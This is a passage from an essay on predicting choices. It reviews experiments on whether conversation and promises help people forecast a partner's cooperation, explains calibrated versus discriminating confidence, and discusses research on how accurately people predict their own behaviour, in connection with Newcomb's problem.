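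| Version | Cooperated | Average estimate | Cooperators' estimate minus defectors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21% | 34% | 6 points |
| Silent meeting first | 24% | 37% | 2 points |
| Talk without promises | 43% | 55% | 16 points |
| Free talk | 77% | 70% | 37 points |

The last column is the average estimate that students gave for partners who cooperated minus the average for partners who defected. It would be 100 for a perfect judge and zero for one with no skill. The small differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The 16-point difference after talk without promises was borderline statistically significant, and the 37-point difference after free talk was clearly significant.

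Most of the skill in the unrestricted version could have come from listening for promises. Of the 61 students who promised to cooperate, 54 did, and of the 13 who made no promise, 3 cooperated. A predictor who expected cooperation only from those who promised it would have been right about 64 of the 74 students, or 86 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for always guessing "cooperate". With these figures a/b is 2.30, almost exactly the ratio at which conditional cooperation breaks even when 77 per cent of people cooperate.

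But besides revealing what people would have done anyway, promises make them more likely to cooperate. Students in the unrestricted version cooperated more often than students in the other versions who were equally optimistic about their partners. He et al. calculate that students' estimates of their partners would alone have led about 62 per cent to cooperate, and attribute the remaining 15 percentage points to the commitment that a promise creates. In the baseline version, where students chose alone, those whom a separate test classed as selfish cooperated much less than the others. In the versions where students met first, the difference was much smaller or absent. Giving everyone the test beforehand would therefore have helped to predict the choices of students who chose alone, but would have helped much less with those who talked first.

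Conversation can also make a poor method of prediction work, which is to guess that a partner made the same choice as oneself. In the small-talk experiment, 87 per cent of the students' guesses about how a partner had treated them matched their own choice towards that partner. Manson and colleagues suggest that the students may have been justifying their own choices, or assuming that other people were like them. Guessing this way gave them no advantage. After free talk in Amsterdam, however, both partners made the same choice in 82 per cent of pairs, so a student who expected this would usually have been right. Partners who have just agreed on a plan can each infer the other's choice from their own, without being good judges of character.

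The small-talk experiment is the better test of whether people can read dispositions, because nobody could have formed an intention about a game they hadn't heard of. Over 90 per cent of the students made the same choice towards both partners, so there was something stable to detect, but their partners failed to detect it. Once Manson and colleagues allowed for the guessers' own choices, partners expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on a scale of psychopathic traits. Lasting dispositions may still be detectable, however. The students chose before they guessed, which may have distorted the guesses, and ten minutes is a short time to get to know two strangers. A psychologist with a file of test results, or a friend of many years, might do better.

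### Telling when a judgement is reliable

A judge with an unimpressive overall record might still be reliable in the cases where they feel sure. If so, a chooser could learn a good deal from hearing how confident the predictor was about them. Two properties matter here. Judges are calibrated if their confidence matches their success, so that, for example, 70 per cent of the judgements they make with 70 per cent confidence are right. Their confidence is discriminating if it tends to be higher when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose that three judges each make 200 predictions:

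| | Less confident half | More confident half | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Says 60%, right 60% | Says 90%, right 90% | 75% |
| Ben | Says 75%, right 75% | Says 75%, right 75% | 75% |
| Clara | Says 80%, right 70% | Says 99%, right 80% | 75% |

Anna is calibrated and discriminating, so we can use her stated confidence to judge how far to trust her in each case. Ben is calibrated too, but he always gives the same figure, so we learn nothing from it beyond his overall record. Clara is more often right when she is surer, but she is overconfident. Someone who knew her record could correct her figures, reading her 99 per cent as 80.

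Most of the prediction experiments asked for a confidence rating. Sparks and colleagues found some evidence that people were more confident when they were right, which suggests that they could somewhat tell their correct predictions from their wrong ones. This does not mean that people who said they were 90 per cent sure were right nine times in ten.

The Amsterdam students' probability estimates were on average 12 or 13 percentage points too high in the first three versions and about 7 points too low after free talk. In the two versions without conversation, He and colleagues found that partners cooperated at about the same rate whether students had rated them likely or unlikely to do so. After free talk, partners whom students had rated more likely to cooperate clearly did so more often.

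The students didn't seem to notice how much a meeting had helped them predict their partner's choice. After only looking at each other for ten seconds, they changed their earlier estimates by an average of 16 or 17 points, though looking didn't help them predict the choice. After talking, they changed their estimates by an average of 27 points whether or not promises were allowed, yet the estimates separated cooperators from defectors more than twice as well when promises were allowed. The amount a judge's opinion changes after a meeting is therefore a poor sign of how much the judge learned from it.

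A chooser who hears that the predictor is 90 per cent confident also needs to know what that confidence is based on. If the predictor is calibrated, about 90 per cent of predictions made with that confidence are right, but this can be true just because nearly everyone chooses the same way.

### Predicting oneself

People have evidence about themselves that no stranger has, and Hájek argued that this usually puts them in a better position than an onlooker to predict their own acts. Experiments on generosity suggest that they often use this evidence badly. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students a few weeks before a charity sale whether they would buy a daffodil. 83 per cent said they would, and the students expected 56 per cent of their peers to buy one, but 43 per cent did. In another experiment, students predicted that they would give away an average of $2.44 out of $5, and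 that others would give $1.83. People who actually had the money gave $1.53.

In both cases, the students' forecasts about other people were much closer to what happened than their forecasts about themselves. They had a fairly realistic idea of how people behave but did not apply it to themselves. At most about half of the students who said they would buy a daffodil did so. The students' predictions about themselves were right at most 60 per cent of the time, barely better than the 57 per cent accuracy of predicting that nobody would buy one.

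This may be partly because people give too much weight to what they hope to do. Helzer and Dunning (2012) found that students predicting their own exam results relied more on the marks they were aiming for, while peers with the same information relied more on the students' past marks and tended to be more accurate. But Vazire (2010) found that people judged their own anxiety better than their friends did, though the friends were better judges of their intelligence. Outsiders' judgments seem most useful when a trait is visible to others and people want to think well of themselves.

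People also sometimes expect too little of themselves, the opposite of the error in the daffodil study. Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould gave some students a chance to cheat and asked others to predict how they themselves would behave in that situation. They described the experiment, which involved 67 students, in The Jury Expert (2012). Big Think's *Are we as moral as we think* reports that participants behaved more morally than they would have predicted. Teper's explanation is that people imagining a temptation don't realise how strongly they will feel emotions such as guilt and fear.

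These results concern generosity, so they don't directly show how well people predict their own choice in Newcomb's problem. In a more relevant study, Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2010) found that students considered their own past and future less predictable than a roommate's. The roommates could say the same, so most people who feel unusually hard to predict must be wrong.

Suppose the predictor fails with one chooser in ten, 90 per cent of these exceptions feel they are exceptions, and so do 80 per cent of everyone else. Among 1,000 choosers, 90 exceptions and 720 ordinary people then have the feeling. Someone who has it should raise her credence that she is an exception from 10 per cent to only 11 per cent. For a stronger case against the predictor's record, she would need a fact about herself that is rarer than this feeling among the people the predictor got right, such as the philosophy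 student's years in military intelligence, and some reason to think the predictor had missed it.
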